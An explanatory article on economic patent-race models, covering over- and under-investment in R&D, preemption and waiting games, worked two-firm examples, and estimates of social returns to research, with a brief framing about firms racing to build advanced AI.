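# Patent race models: whether rivals invest too much, whether a lead decides the race, and what carries over to advanced AI

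## What a patent race is and how economists model one

A patent race is a contest in which firms spend on research to be first to a discovery. The usual prize is a patent, a temporary legal monopoly on an invention, though Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues note in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a patent often leaves room for imitators. The idea does not depend on patent law, because the contest is a race whenever finishing just ahead of a rival earns a firm much more than finishing just behind.

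The sequencing of the human genome is an example of such a race. In 1998 a private company, Celera Genomics, set out to beat the publicly funded Human Genome Project. The Project then moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and worked faster during 1999, as Doraszelski (2003) recounts in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*. Cases this clear are rare. The economics blog IPdigit notes that firms file patents for many reasons besides beating a rival, which makes real patent races hard to identify and helps explain why there is far more theory about them than measurement.

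People ask two questions about a patent race: whether the competitors together spend too much or too little on research, and whether a lead settles the outcome or leaves the firm behind with reason to keep competing. The answer to one question doesn't settle the other. Rivals that stay level to the end may together spend most of what the prize is worth. If one rival gives up at the start, the leader can work at a monopolist's pace, which wastes little of the prize but may delay the discovery. Both questions now arise about the companies competing to build advanced AI, where leads may be short, rivals see only part of each other's progress, and a disaster could harm every competitor.

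### One firm and no rival

Nearly every model in this field uses a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If a laboratory's hazard rate of discovery is 0.11 a year, its chance of success in the next short interval is about 0.11 times the length of that interval in years. Its chance over a full year is a little over 10 percent, and the average wait is 1/0.11, or about nine years. When the rate is constant, past failure does not change the chance of success, so after nine years without a discovery the average remaining wait is still about nine years.

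Suppose that effort u produces a hazard rate of exactly u, that discovery brings a prize P, that research costs c(u) a year for as long as it continues, and that the interest rate is r. Call the value of the project V. An owner who sold the project and banked the money would earn rV a year. An owner who keeps it pays the running cost and has a chance u each year of exchanging something worth V for something worth P. In equilibrium the two must match:

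rV = u(P − V) − c(u)

Solving for V gives

V = (uP − c(u)) / (r + u)

Fudenberg and colleagues use this expression for a firm working alone at a constant discovery rate. The interest rate and the hazard rate are both in the denominator because interest makes a late prize worth less and discovery ends the stream of costs.

Numbers help here. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, works with a prize of 0.23, an interest rate of 5 percent and a running cost of u²/2. Taking the unit of money as $100 million, the prize is $23 million. A firm with no rival would then face these choices:

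| Effort (hazard rate per year) | Average wait | Running cost per year | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 years | $0.1 million | $10.3 million |
| 0.11 | 9 years | $0.6 million | $12.0 million |
| 0.20 | 5 years | $2.0 million | $10.4 million |

The middle row shows the firm's best choice of effort. Going slower saves money but delays the prize too long, and going faster costs more than the earlier date is worth, since doubling the effort quadruples the running cost. In general, the firm raises its effort until the marginal cost equals P − V, the gain from finishing now instead of continuing to hold an unfinished project. With this cost function, u = P − V, and the best effort is √(r² + 2rP) − r.

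At an interest rate of 10 percent, the project is worth less, about $9.3 million, yet the firm works harder on it, at a rate of 0.14. The higher interest rate lowers the value of the unfinished project but not the prize for completing it, so the firm gains more by finishing.

A rival adds one term to the equation. If the rival discovers at rate v and the loser of the race receives L, the right-hand side gains v(L − V), because the rival may finish at any moment and leave the firm with L instead of a project worth V. If the rival matches the firm's effort of 0.11 and losers get nothing, the project's value falls from $12.0 million to $7.1 million, even though the firm's laboratory is no worse than before.

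### Too much compared with what?

A claim that firms over-invest needs a benchmark, and economists commonly use two. The cooperative benchmark is the research effort that would maximise the firms' joint payoff, as if one owner ran all the laboratories. The social optimum is the effort that would maximise everyone's welfare, including that of customers and bystanders. The two are the same only if the research brings no gains or losses to anyone outside the firms.

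For the lone firm above, an effort of 0.11 is best for its owners. If the discovery is worth as much to consumers as it is to the firm, its full value is $46 million, and the same formula gives a socially best effort of 0.17. The average wait would then be six years instead of nine. At an effort of 0.14, the firm would be investing too much by its owners' standard but too little by society's.

In practice, whether a discovery is worth more to society or to the firm that makes it is less settled than the example implies. Pollock (2008), in *The Economics of Knowledge*, a review of the theory, observes that patent-race models generally assume a discovery is worth at least as much to society as to the firm. There are good reasons to assume this, since consumers usually pay less for a new product than it is worth to them, and other firms and later projects can use the knowledge. Doraszelski cites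 1977 case studies by Edwin Mansfield and colleagues of seventeen industrial innovations, in which the median return was 56 percent to society and 25 percent to the innovating firm. Seventeen cases are weak evidence for a general figure, though the difference is large. But Doraszelski also gives reasons to think private gains may exceed social ones. Firms can profit at everyone else's expense by building "fences" of patents around a core invention to block substitutes and improvements, and by amassing patent portfolios that keep newcomers out.

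Many theorists avoid this problem by assuming that the firms capture the discovery's whole social value. The two benchmarks then coincide. A proof of "excessive" research in such a model shows that the firms are hurting each other, but it does not by itself show that the public would be better off with less research.

Rivals together can never do better than the cooperative benchmark of a single owner, because the owner could copy whatever the rivals were going to do. Economists call the shortfall rent dissipation, meaning that the competitors lose part or all of the prize's value through their choices of effort or timing. Firms dissipate rents when they overspend, and also when each holds back and waits for the other.

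### Fixing a plan or responding to the rival

To model a race between two firms, an economist has to define what counts as a strategy. In the simplest models, each firm commits to a level of spending, or a schedule of spending over time, before the race starts. Game theorists call this an open-loop strategy. In other models, each firm can revise its spending as it learns how much progress both firms have made.

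The choice matters because a firm that can bind itself in advance can make threats, and some threats are absurd. Suppose a firm left alone in the race would clear $10 million, but if both firms stayed to the end, the leader would lose $1 million and the follower $3 million. Quitting costs nothing. The leader decides first whether to stay, and the follower sees the decision. If the follower announces beforehand that it will keep spending whatever happens, a leader that believes the announcement quits to avoid losing $1 million, and the follower collects the $10 million. Each firm's plan is the best reply to the other's, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution of game theory. The result is strange because the firm that was behind has driven out the firm that was ahead.

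The announcement is hollow. If the leader stayed, the follower would have to choose between losing $3 million and losing nothing, and it would quit. In 1965 the game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard to exclude such cases. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every planned response, including every threat, would be worth carrying out when the time came. In the example only one outcome passes: the leader stays and the follower drops out. Fudenberg and colleagues adopt the standard for this reason, remarking that without it "followers can preempt leaders". (In their model a head start in research does the work that the first move does here.)

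Subgame perfection rules out threats and promises that a firm would have no interest in carrying out when the time came, but it allows commitments that change the firm's incentives. A firm that has already paid for a laboratory and signed its scientists to long contracts has changed what it would lose by quitting, so its threat to continue may be credible.

In one class of models the distinction makes no difference. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, allowed each firm to adjust its research continuously in response to the date and every firm's accumulated knowledge. In equilibrium the firms respond only to the date. Past research in her model has no effect on today's chance of discovery, so a firm has no reason to react to what its rivals have accumulated. Effort varies with the date because of two special assumptions, that the race has a fixed final date and that firms discount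 their costs but not the prize. Doraszelski shows that each firm's effort stays constant when the horizon is endless and firms discount both.

### Where the models divide

Pollock sums up the answers to many of the field's questions as "it depends on the model". That is fair, and most of the differences between models' answers come from a handful of assumptions.

The most basic difference between models is whether knowledge accumulates. In a memoryless race, past research does not affect today's chance of discovery, so no firm can be ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues object that such a contest is hardly a race. One remedy is a multi-stage race, in which a firm must complete several steps in order. Another is to let experience raise the hazard rate directly. In Doraszelski's 2003 model, the hazard rate is the sum of two terms, one that depends on current effort and one that grows with the firm's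 stock of knowledge. Research adds to this stock and forgetting reduces it. The memoryless race is the special case in which the second term is zero.

When firms can be ahead or behind, it matters whether the follower can leapfrog the leader, meaning overtake it in accumulated progress. A firm with half its rival's experience could still win by luck without leapfrogging, but having no prospect of ever becoming the favourite can be enough to make it quit.

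Models also differ in what rivals can see. Reinganum separates "knowledge", what a firm has learned about its own project, from "information", what firms know about each other. Her firms know the prizes and the odds but not one another's findings. In other theorists' models, each firm sees its rival's progress either immediately or after a delay, called an information lag. A lag gives a follower the chance to catch up before the leader notices.

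What the loser gets mainly affects how much research firms do. Under a winner-take-all prize, the first firm to succeed gets everything and the others nothing. If imitation is profitable, a rival's success hurts a firm less and may even benefit it. The timing of costs also affects spending. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1993), a survey of these models, Castañeda explains that firms facing an extra rival spend less if they pay for their research in one sum at the start, but more if they pay as they go.

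The last assumption, about who bears the harm, plays little part in the classic models, where one firm harms another by reducing its chance of winning the prize. A race to build a dangerous technology may also carry a shared hazard, a risk that development causes a disaster and ends every firm's payoff, including the winner's, no matter which firm caused it.

### From Barzel to the models of the 1980s

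Economists had long recognised that an inventor who captures only part of an invention's benefits may do too little research. In 1968 Yoram Barzel pointed to an opposing force, since competition to be first can bring an innovation into use too early. Around the same time F. M. Scherer studied research rivalry between two firms, and in the 1970s Morton Kamien and Nancy Schwartz wrote a long series of papers on how a firm should run its research under the threat of competition. Only that firm makes decisions in their models. Vickers (1985) explains in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, an Oxford thesis, that rivals in such models are part of the environment and the modeller specifies their behaviour in advance.

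Economists then used game theory to model rivals who also make choices. Loury (1979) and Lee and Wilde (1980), both titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, introduced the two memoryless models that later writers built on. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published related work in 1980, and Reinganum's papers of 1981 and 1982 allowed research to vary over time. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modeled the race as an auction, in which an established monopolist outbids a newcomer because it has more to lose than the newcomer has to gain. Vickers thought the auction model was clear but limited, because a firm that bids only once cannot react to anything.

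Economists began to focus on how firms react to each other during a race in 1983, when Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Jean Tirole analysed how a small head start can drive a rival out. Vickers and Christopher Harris were working on the same problem and published their results in 1985. To solve their model, they had to leave out the uncertainty that Loury and his successors had included in models without any interaction during the race. Two 1987 papers, one by Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro and the other by Harris and Vickers, combined uncertainty with interaction. In these models, each stage of the research takes a random length of time, and each firm adjusts its effort as the firms' positions change.

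## The case that racing firms spend too much

When a firm decides how much to spend on a race, it counts everything it would gain by winning, including what it would take from its rivals. Suppose laboratory A will complete an invention worth $23 million in June, and laboratory B will complete the same invention in July. If B can finish in May instead, it gains the whole $23 million, so it would pay almost that much to speed up. But the two firms together gain only the value of having the invention a month earlier, which is about $96,000 at an annual interest rate of 5 percent, and the rest of B's gain is A's loss. The economists Sah and Stiglitz note that in some patent races the private return is all or nothing, while the social return is only the benefit of having the invention sooner.

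Nobody in the example has misjudged anything. B's spending makes sense for B, and would even if B knew exactly how much it cost A.

Real firms rarely know when they will finish, so in these models a firm's spending instead sets its hazard rate, the chance that it makes the discovery in the next short interval if it has not done so already. Each firm is willing to pay for two effects of spending more. Higher spending raises the chance that some firm makes the discovery soon, which benefits the firms jointly, and it raises the chance that this firm gets there before the others, which only moves the prize from one owner to another.

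### Paying once, or paying until someone wins

In Loury's 1979 model, n identical firms each make a single payment x at the start. The payment buys a constant hazard rate h(x), with diminishing returns once x is large enough. The first firm to succeed collects income worth P and the others get nothing. Write a for the combined hazard rate of a firm's rivals and r for the interest rate. The firm's expected profit is then

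P·h(x) / (a + h(x) + r) − x

The fraction multiplying P is the firm's chance of winning, marked down for the wait. The firm raises its payment until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to the expected prize:

P·h′(x)·(a + r) / (a + r + h(x))² = 1

Here h′(x) is the extra hazard rate that one more dollar buys. Rivals affect the decision only through a, in two ways. A faster rival makes speed more valuable, because a slow firm will probably lose. It also makes defeat more likely whatever the firm does, and the firm can't recover its payment. The first effect, which encourages spending, is larger until a + r reaches the firm's own hazard rate, after which the second is larger. When the firms are identical, a single rival has the same hazard rate as the firm, so a + r already exceeds the firm's own rate. Each additional rival therefore lowers the return on the last dollar, and every firm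 cuts its payment.

The industry as a whole still does more research. Loury shows that discovery comes earlier on average as firms join, provided that when one firm does slightly more research, the others cut theirs only slightly.

Lee and Wilde changed one thing in 1980, the timing of the payments. Their firms pay x a year until somebody wins, possibly on top of a fixed cost F for entering. Expected profit becomes

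(P·h(x) − x) / (a + h(x) + r) − F

The running cost now sits above the same denominator as the prize. A new rival shortens the race, so it reduces the firm's expected bill as well as its expected winnings. The best level of spending satisfies

(a + r)(P·h′(x) − 1) = h(x) − x·h′(x)

If a firm expects to cover its costs, the right-hand side must be positive at its level of spending, so P·h′(x) − 1 is positive too. An increase in a therefore raises the left-hand side without changing the right-hand side. Another dollar of spending is then worth more than it costs, so the firm spends more.

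A new rival lowers the value of a firm's unfinished project but not the value of the prize, so the firm gains more by finishing.

A numerical example shows how much the two models differ. The prize is $23 million and the interest rate is 5 percent. A hazard rate of 0.11 costs either $2.4 million once or $0.6 million a year, and doubling the rate quadruples the cost. With these costs, a firm without rivals chooses about the same effort in both models.

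| Firms | Effort of each firm, single payment | Average wait | Effort of each firm, yearly payments | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 9 years | 0.11 | 9 years |
| 2 | 0.12 | 4.2 years | 0.17 | 3.0 years |
| 3 | 0.11 | 3.1 years | 0.19 | 1.8 years |
| 4 | 0.10 | 2.5 years | 0.20 | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 0.07 | 1.4 years | 0.22 | 0.5 years |

The slight rise from one firm to two under a single payment doesn't contradict Loury, whose result begins with two firms. A lone firm's hazard rate of 0.11 is well above the interest rate of 0.05, so a first, weak rival would lead it to invest more. Lee's *Microeconomic Foundations of Research and Development* (1978) reports that Kamien and Schwartz found a similar pattern in 1976, with a firm's effort greatest at some intermediate degree of rivalry. Rivals in their model made no choices of their own. When every firm chooses, identical competitors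 already face more rivalry than the level at which effort peaks.

Reinganum considers yearly payments more realistic because a firm could and would stop its research once a rival won the patent. That seems right for salaries and materials, but less so for a purpose-built plant. Most projects involve both kinds of spending, so how an extra rival affects a given firm's budget has to be determined from data.

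The case for overspending holds under either assumption about payments. Lee and Wilde list four of Loury's conclusions, and the change in payments overturns two of them, that each firm's effort falls as rivals arrive and that free entry leaves firms too small to research efficiently. The other two still hold. Each firm invests more than is best for the group, and too many firms enter. In the single-payment example, two firms would each choose a hazard rate of 0.07 under common ownership, but they choose 0.12 as rivals.

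### Too many firms in the race

An entrant makes the same kind of error as a firm that invests too much. It considers whether its expected winnings cover its costs but ignores how its entry affects the firms already racing.

Suppose firms pay yearly, as in the right-hand columns of the table, and opening a laboratory costs $3 million. A lone firm would clear $9.1 million after that cost. A second firm would expect $6.4 million before that cost, so it enters. A third would expect $4.2 million and a fourth $3.1 million, so they enter too. A fifth would expect only $2.4 million, so it stays out. After paying for their laboratories, the four firms have about $0.3 million left between them. One owner controlling the whole field would have opened a single laboratory and kept the $9.1 million.

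The fourth firm expects to gain $3.1 million by entering and can easily overlook the $3.3 million that the other three lose between them. Its research brings the discovery forward by about six months, but that benefit is smaller than the extra cost of having four firms that each work harder than the original three did.

The number of firms that enter depends on the research technology. Loury finds that if research has diminishing returns from the first dollar and no fixed cost, firms keep entering without limit, because a small enough laboratory can always expect some profit. If returns increase at first, so that very small laboratories are inefficient, a finite number of firms enter, and entry stops when expected profits reach zero. The competitors then spend the whole expected value of the prize on trying to win it, so rent dissipation is complete.

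Loury's firms are also too small. Each stops short of the scale that gives the highest hazard rate per dollar, so the industry would get more from its money with fewer, larger laboratories. This particular waste disappears in Lee and Wilde's model, where firms pay for research yearly. Those firms operate at or above the most efficient scale because they would otherwise make a loss.

Lee compares the two models and adds that when competition has driven firms' profits to zero, the industry always spends more in total on research than a monopolist would. A monopolist's spending is the right benchmark for judging how the firms affect each other, though it may not be the right one for judging what is best for the public.

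### Deadlines, risk and the product market

Both models hold each firm's effort fixed for the whole race, whereas Reinganum's two models let it vary over time. *Dynamic games of innovation* (Reinganum, 1981) includes the case in which every firm can use every other firm's findings. In the 1982 model, findings stay private. Reinganum proves there that with perfect patent protection each firm's effort rises as the race's final date approaches, and that adding rivals raises every firm's effort at every moment before that date.

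At the final date, the number of rivals doesn't affect a firm's effort. A project that is about to expire is worth nothing unless it succeeds at once, so the firm gains the entire prize by finishing, and rivals can't lower the unfinished project's value any further. With enough rivals, an unfinished project is worth almost nothing much earlier in the race too. As the number of firms grows without limit, each firm's effort approaches the level it would choose if its unfinished project had no value. Nothing in her model stops more firms from entering, since expected profit stays above zero for any number of firms.

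Her agreement with Lee and Wilde about extra rivals is weaker corroboration than it looks. Vickers shows that her equilibrium becomes a special case of theirs if firms discount the prize as well as their costs and the final date is far off. He took this as a reason to use the simpler model.

All of these models fix the prize before the race begins, so they leave out the market in which the winner will sell. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) includes that market and distinguishes two kinds of competition. Competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond the social optimum, while competition in the existing product market reduces innovation relative to monopoly. An industry with many laboratories may therefore innovate too much and one with many sellers too little, and an economist cannot tell which kind of competition is at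 work by counting firms.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz also found that racing firms may research too fast while taking too little risk. The claim about speed has held up better than the claim about risk. Among the later papers that Pollock reviews, one from 1985 also finds that firms take too little risk, one from 1987 finds that they take too much, and one from 1986 finds that either can happen, depending on how lopsided the distribution of returns is.

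Adding firms doesn't always increase the total amount of research. Sah and Stiglitz let each firm run several projects aimed at the same innovation. In their model, the total doesn't depend on the number of firms, because a few firms with many projects each do as much research as many firms with a few. Pollock notes that this result relies heavily on fierce price competition in the product market. Still, it is a reason for caution about the table above, which assumes one laboratory per firm.

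### Two firms, worked through

The two-firm version in Doraszelski's 2008 paper makes the size of the loss easy to compute. It takes over the yearly payments, drops the entry cost, and allows the loser a payoff L. The value V of the race to one firm satisfies

rV = h₁(P − V) + h₂(L − V) − c(u)

This is the lone firm's equation with the rival's term added, where h₁ and h₂ are the hazard rates of the firm and its rival. In his winner-take-all example, L is zero, and effort, cost (u²/2) and the interest rate (0.05) are the same as for the lone firm. He prints the prize as 0.23, but his results fit a prize of 3/13, or about 0.2308.

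As before, the firm's best effort is u = P − V. The rival faces the same problem and chooses the same effort, so in equilibrium

rV = u(P − V) − uV − u²/2

Replacing V with P − u and collecting terms leaves a quadratic equation in effort:

(3/2)u² − (P − r)u − rP = 0

Its positive solution is u = 0.1667. Each firm's project is then worth 0.0641, and the two together 0.1282.

Now let one owner run both laboratories. The owner collects P whichever laboratory succeeds, so the joint value W satisfies rW = 2u(P − W) − u². The best effort is u = P − W, which leads to

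u² + ru − rP = 0

The solution is 0.0853 for each laboratory, and the joint value is 0.1455. The rivals work almost twice as hard as a common owner would have them work and end up with 12 percent less.

If 0.01 stands for $1 million, each rival spends $1.4 million a year, and the average wait for the prize is three years. Under common ownership, each laboratory spends under $0.4 million a year, and the wait is nearly six years. Racing brings the prize sooner, which raises its present value by $2.2 million, but the extra research costs $3.9 million, so the firms lose about $1.7 million.

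Each firm spends too much because it ignores the loss it imposes on its rival by finishing first. That loss is V − L, the value of the rival's unfinished project less any consolation prize, and in the winner-take-all race it comes to 0.0641, or $6.4 million. Duplicating laboratories does not cause the waste here. A common owner makes $14.5 million with two laboratories and only $12.1 million with one, because costs rise so steeply with speed that two slow laboratories are cheaper than one fast one.

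Both firms would gain from an agreement to slow down, but each would want to break it. If both hold to an effort of 0.0853, each firm's project is worth $7.3 million. A firm that expects the other to comply does best by raising its effort to 0.149, which increases the value of its own project to $8.2 million and reduces the other's to $5.6 million. If both cheat, each project is worth $6.4 million, the same as without the agreement. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does.

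Firms in this race also respond to each other's effort. Doraszelski shows that whenever the loser's payoff is below the value of staying in the race, each firm's best reply to a harder-working rival is to work harder. When one firm speeds up, its rival's project becomes less valuable, which gives the rival more reason to finish. An efficiency gain or a subsidy at one laboratory would therefore tend to raise effort at both.

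### How far the result reaches

Doraszelski's comparison leaves out consumers' gains. A planner who counted them would base effort at the two laboratories on the discovery's full social value. If that value were twice the private prize, the planner would choose an effort of 0.129 at each laboratory. The rivals' effort of 0.167 would still be too high, but by much less than when consumers are left out. Their effort would be optimal if the social value were about 3.1 times the private prize, or $72 million, and too low if it were higher.

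This break-even point rises steeply with the number of competitors. With four firms, the social value would have to be nearly eight times the private prize to justify the pace, and with ten firms, more than twenty times. The charge of overspending is therefore fairly easy to answer when two firms race for something of wide public benefit, but hard to answer when many firms compete. These multiples come from one cost function and one interest rate, so they can't be applied to a real industry. The direction of the effect is fairly general, though, because firms speed up as the number of rivals grows, while the discovery's value to the public stays the same.

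The models also assume that each laboratory's chance of success is independent of the others', so a second laboratory is as likely to succeed as the first. In practice, rivals often try similar approaches and get stuck on the same obstacle. Vickers found that as rivals' chances of success become more correlated, fewer firms stay in the race, while effort rises under some conditions but not others. Correlation therefore eases the problem of too many entrants but may not ease the problem of too much effort.

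A deeper restriction is that these races are memoryless. Past spending gives a firm no advantage, so neither firm in the worked example ever falls behind or has a reason to quit. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that preemption is impossible in such races, and that this is why the models predict vigorous competition until the discovery. The calculation of waste therefore applies to firms that stay level. It would overstate the waste in any race where a follower sees that it is beaten and stops spending.

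The models also assume a fixed reward and a winner who takes all of it. Lee, who helped build one of the models, called these assumptions "clearly unrealistic". The value of a cheaper production process, for example, depends on how much the firm sells and how buyers respond to price, and the models include neither. The assumption that losers get nothing matters most, because the whole argument depends on one firm's success harming another. Reinganum gives an example in which imitators share the reward equally with the innovator, and each firm does less research when there are more rivals.

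## The case that racing firms spend too little

A firm that can cheaply copy a rival's invention has little reason to hurry. It can save its research money, let the rival take the risk of failure, and sell a copy once the invention works. If the rival reasons the same way, both go slowly and the discovery comes late.

Firms may do too little research even under a perfect patent, because much of a discovery's value goes to customers and later inventors. The case for overspending rests on the harm a winner does to its rivals, which can't exceed the prize they were competing for, while the benefits that firms ignore can be larger than the prize. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, give electricity and the computer as examples of discoveries that may have earned their inventors little compared with what everyone else gained.

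### When the loser can copy

In the two-firm equation of the previous section, copying enters through L, the loser's payoff. L was zero in the winner-take-all race. Doraszelski also works out the opposite extreme, in which the loser copies the invention at once and at no cost, so both firms receive $23 million whoever makes the discovery. L then equals P, and the equation for one firm becomes

rV = 2u(P − V) − u²/2

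The firm's best effort is still u = P − V. Replacing V with P − u gives

(3/2)u² + ru − rP = 0

The positive solution is u = 0.0726, less than half the effort of 0.1667 in the winner-take-all race and well below the 0.11 that a firm would choose if it had no rival. The average wait for the discovery is almost seven years.

A common owner would collect $46 million from the discovery, since both firms could sell the product, and would run each laboratory at 0.1290, cutting the average wait to under four years. The two projects would be worth $33.3 million together, compared with $31.6 million when the firms decide separately. The loss is about 5 percent, here because the firms invest too little, compared with 12 percent in the winner-take-all race.

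The example overstates what copiers earn, because two sellers usually compete the price down. Suppose instead that the firms split a single prize of $23 million equally, whoever wins. Each firm would choose an effort of 0.048, while a common owner would choose 0.085 for each, so the average wait would be more than ten years instead of about six. If copying also reduces the winner's sales, the delay is longer.

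An agreement to work harder would be as fragile as the agreement to slow down was in the winner-take-all race. If both firms in Doraszelski's example kept to the agreed effort of 0.1290, each project would be worth $16.6 million. But a firm that trusted the other to comply would do best by cutting its effort to 0.056, which would raise its project's value to $17.5 million and lower the other's to $14.6 million. If neither complied, each project would be worth $15.8 million.

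### The point where a race becomes a waiting game

Most markets lie somewhere between free copying and winner-take-all. Doraszelski proves that, judged by their joint payoff, firms invest too much exactly when V, the value of staying in the race, exceeds L, the loser's payoff, and too little exactly when L exceeds V. When L is higher, a firm's success helps its rival, and the firm ignores that benefit just as it ignores the harm to its rival in a winner-take-all race.

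The table keeps the winner's prize at $23 million and varies what the loser gets.

| Loser's payoff as a share of the prize | Effort of each rival | Average wait | Effort of each laboratory under common ownership | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.167 | 3.0 years | 0.085 | 5.9 years |
| 25% | 0.138 | 3.6 years | 0.098 | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 0.112 | 4.5 years | 0.109 | 4.6 years |
| 75% | 0.090 | 5.5 years | 0.119 | 4.2 years |
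| 100% | 0.073 | 6.9 years | 0.129 | 3.9 years |

Firms switch from over-investing to under-investing when the loser's payoff passes about 52 percent of the prize, or $12.1 million. That is also what the project would be worth to a firm with no rival. At that payoff, a firm is equally well off whenever its rival succeeds, or if it never does, so it works at the pace it would choose alone. A common owner would choose the same pace.

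The firms' reactions to each other also reverse when losing is better than staying in the race. Each firm then eases off as its rival speeds up, whereas in the winner-take-all race it would speed up too. Doraszelski calls the first pattern a waiting game and the second a preemption game. Neither firm stops work altogether in his model. With free copying, a firm would choose an effort of 0.11 if its rival were idle, but only 0.056 if the rival worked at 0.129. In a waiting game, a subsidy to one laboratory would therefore tend to slow the other.

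A government that could set the payoffs for both the winner and the loser could speed up a race that is too slow or slow down one that is too fast. If the discovery is worth $23 million in total, the best effort for each laboratory is 0.0853. Laboratories would choose that effort if the winner received $11.2 million and the loser nothing, or if the winner received $15.8 million and the loser $7.3 million. The second arrangement leaves them much better off. On this reasoning, a patent that lets some of the value go to the loser can be better than a perfect one, though a patent that lets too much go causes delay.

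The analysis so far covers only the firms' joint payoff. It leaves out customers' gains and knowledge spillovers, which are the benefits other firms get from research without paying its full cost. Where losing is better than staying in the race, both add to the existing shortfall in spending. Where winning matters more, they may or may not be large enough to justify the rivals' haste.

### Measuring what the public gains

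Economists usually measure these benefits as rates of return, which work like an annual interest rate on the money spent. The private return is what the innovating firm earns, and the social return is what everyone gains. In *Social and Private Rates of Return from Industrial Innovations*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1977) studied seventeen innovations one at a time and found the medians cited earlier, 25 percent private and 56 percent social.

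Suppose a new metal lets appliance makers charge $1 less for each of 10 million appliances a year and earns its inventor $5 million. The social benefit that year is about $15 million, of which $10 million goes to appliance buyers. Mansfield's group also subtracted the profits lost on products each innovation replaced, added imitators' profits, and counted a share of the firm's failed research as part of each innovation's cost.

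Critics complained that the sample contained only successes. Mansfield (1996), in *Estimating Social and Private Returns from Innovations*, replied that his group had picked at random from the recent innovations of firms that agreed to take part. Many had earned low or negative private returns, and even these tended to have very high social returns. The gap between the two returns was wider for important innovations and for those that competitors could copy cheaply. Among innovations that cost the same to copy, a patent made little or no difference to the gap. These patterns come from about twenty innovations, all now half a century old.

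None of the innovations led directly to new products in other industries, so the study could not measure spillovers of that kind. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, looked for them in the records of listed US firms. One firm's research can help firms that use similar technology, because they learn from it, and hurt firms that sell similar products, because they lose customers. A maker of medical scanners and a maker of cameras, for instance, might use the same kind of sensor without competing for customers. The three economists measured closeness in technology by comparing firms' patents, and closeness in the market by comparing the industries they sold in.

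A surge in demand could raise many firms' research and productivity together, which would look like a spillover. To separate the two, the study used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others. It found that firms gained much more by learning from other firms' research than they lost when rivals' research drew away customers, and that the social return to research was at least twice the private return.

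Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen applied the method to a larger sample, with data up to 2015, in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (2019). They estimated that an extra dollar of research returns 58 percent a year to society and 14 percent to the firm that spends it. They also found somewhat stronger evidence than before that firms do more research when others do. In Doraszelski's model, firms behave like this when they would rather stay in the race than copy. Other models can produce the same pattern, so this is only weak evidence that waiting games are not typical of large American firms and that any shortfall comes mainly from benefits to outsiders.

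More recent estimates of the gap between social and private returns are smaller. *Quantifying Knowledge Spillovers Using Firm and Product Dynamics* (Adhami, 2025) avoids patent data, because manufacturing produces 10 percent of US output but 64 percent of patents, and uses the ages at which firms close instead. If inventors learn a lot from earlier inventions, new products improve quickly, old ones lose customers sooner, and more firms shut down. After separating closures caused by this steady decline from those caused by sudden misfortune, Adhami infers a gap of 16 percentage points, compared with 20 to 45 points in Bloom and colleagues' work. The 16-point figure covers only knowledge spillovers, because consumers' gains in the model exactly offset the sales that new products take from old ones. Adhami also reports a 2022 study by Arqué-Castells and Spulber, whose estimate of the gap fell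 from 40 points to 30 when they accounted for technology that firms transfer voluntarily.

All of the studies find that research is worth considerably more to society than to the firm that pays for it, although their estimates of the gap differ by a factor of nearly three.

### Spillovers against duplication in the whole economy

A gap between returns doesn't show how much more research an economy should do, because extra laboratories may repeat each other's work and the return can fall quickly as spending rises. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 2000) models a growing economy in which some forces push research spending too low and others push it too high. Firms tend to spend too little because they capture only part of consumers' gains and because their discoveries help later inventors. They also tend to spend too much, since a new product takes profits from the one it replaces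 and laboratories working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts.

Jones and Williams then calibrated the model, choosing parameter values that fit what economists know about the real economy. Under most plausible values, firms did less research than would be best for society. The only exceptions involved strong duplication of research. In an earlier paper, *Measuring The Social Return To R&D* (1998), Jones and Williams concluded from conservative estimates that the best level of research spending was at least two to four times the actual level.

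Jones and Summers later calculated the average return to research, which helps explain why duplication so rarely reverses the result. The United States spends about 2.7 percent of its national income on research each year, and income per person grows by about 1.8 percent. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a permanent gain of 1.8 percent is worth 36 percent of a year's income. If research causes all the growth, each dollar spent on it therefore brings about $13 in benefits. Jones and Summers lower this to a conservative figure of about $5 after corrections that include counting the investment in equipment that new ideas require.

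To find the return on an extra dollar, they use a standard equation for productivity growth:

g = δ · A^(θ−1) · R^σ

Here A is the level of productivity, R is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. Duplication makes σ smaller. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if σ is 1, but raises it by only 17 percent if σ is 0.23. The other parameter, θ, measures how much existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier.

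When growth is steady, g must equal σn/(1 − θ), where n is the growth rate of the research workforce. With growth of 1.8 percent and a workforce growing by 2 percent, σ must be 0.9 times (1 − θ). Severe duplication (a low σ) therefore implies large spillovers to later research (a high θ), because otherwise the economy could not have grown as fast as it did. With σ at 0.90 and no help from past knowledge, an extra dollar of research brings $9.00 in benefits, before corrections for equipment and similar factors. With σ at 0.23, it still brings $3.70.

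This link between duplication and spillovers holds for the economy as a whole, where one industry's discoveries can make up for another's wasted effort, but it need not hold in a single patent race. Laboratories in a race all seek the same discovery, so duplication is likely to be unusually high, and later inventors may or may not be able to use the discovery.

### High returns in a race that is too fast

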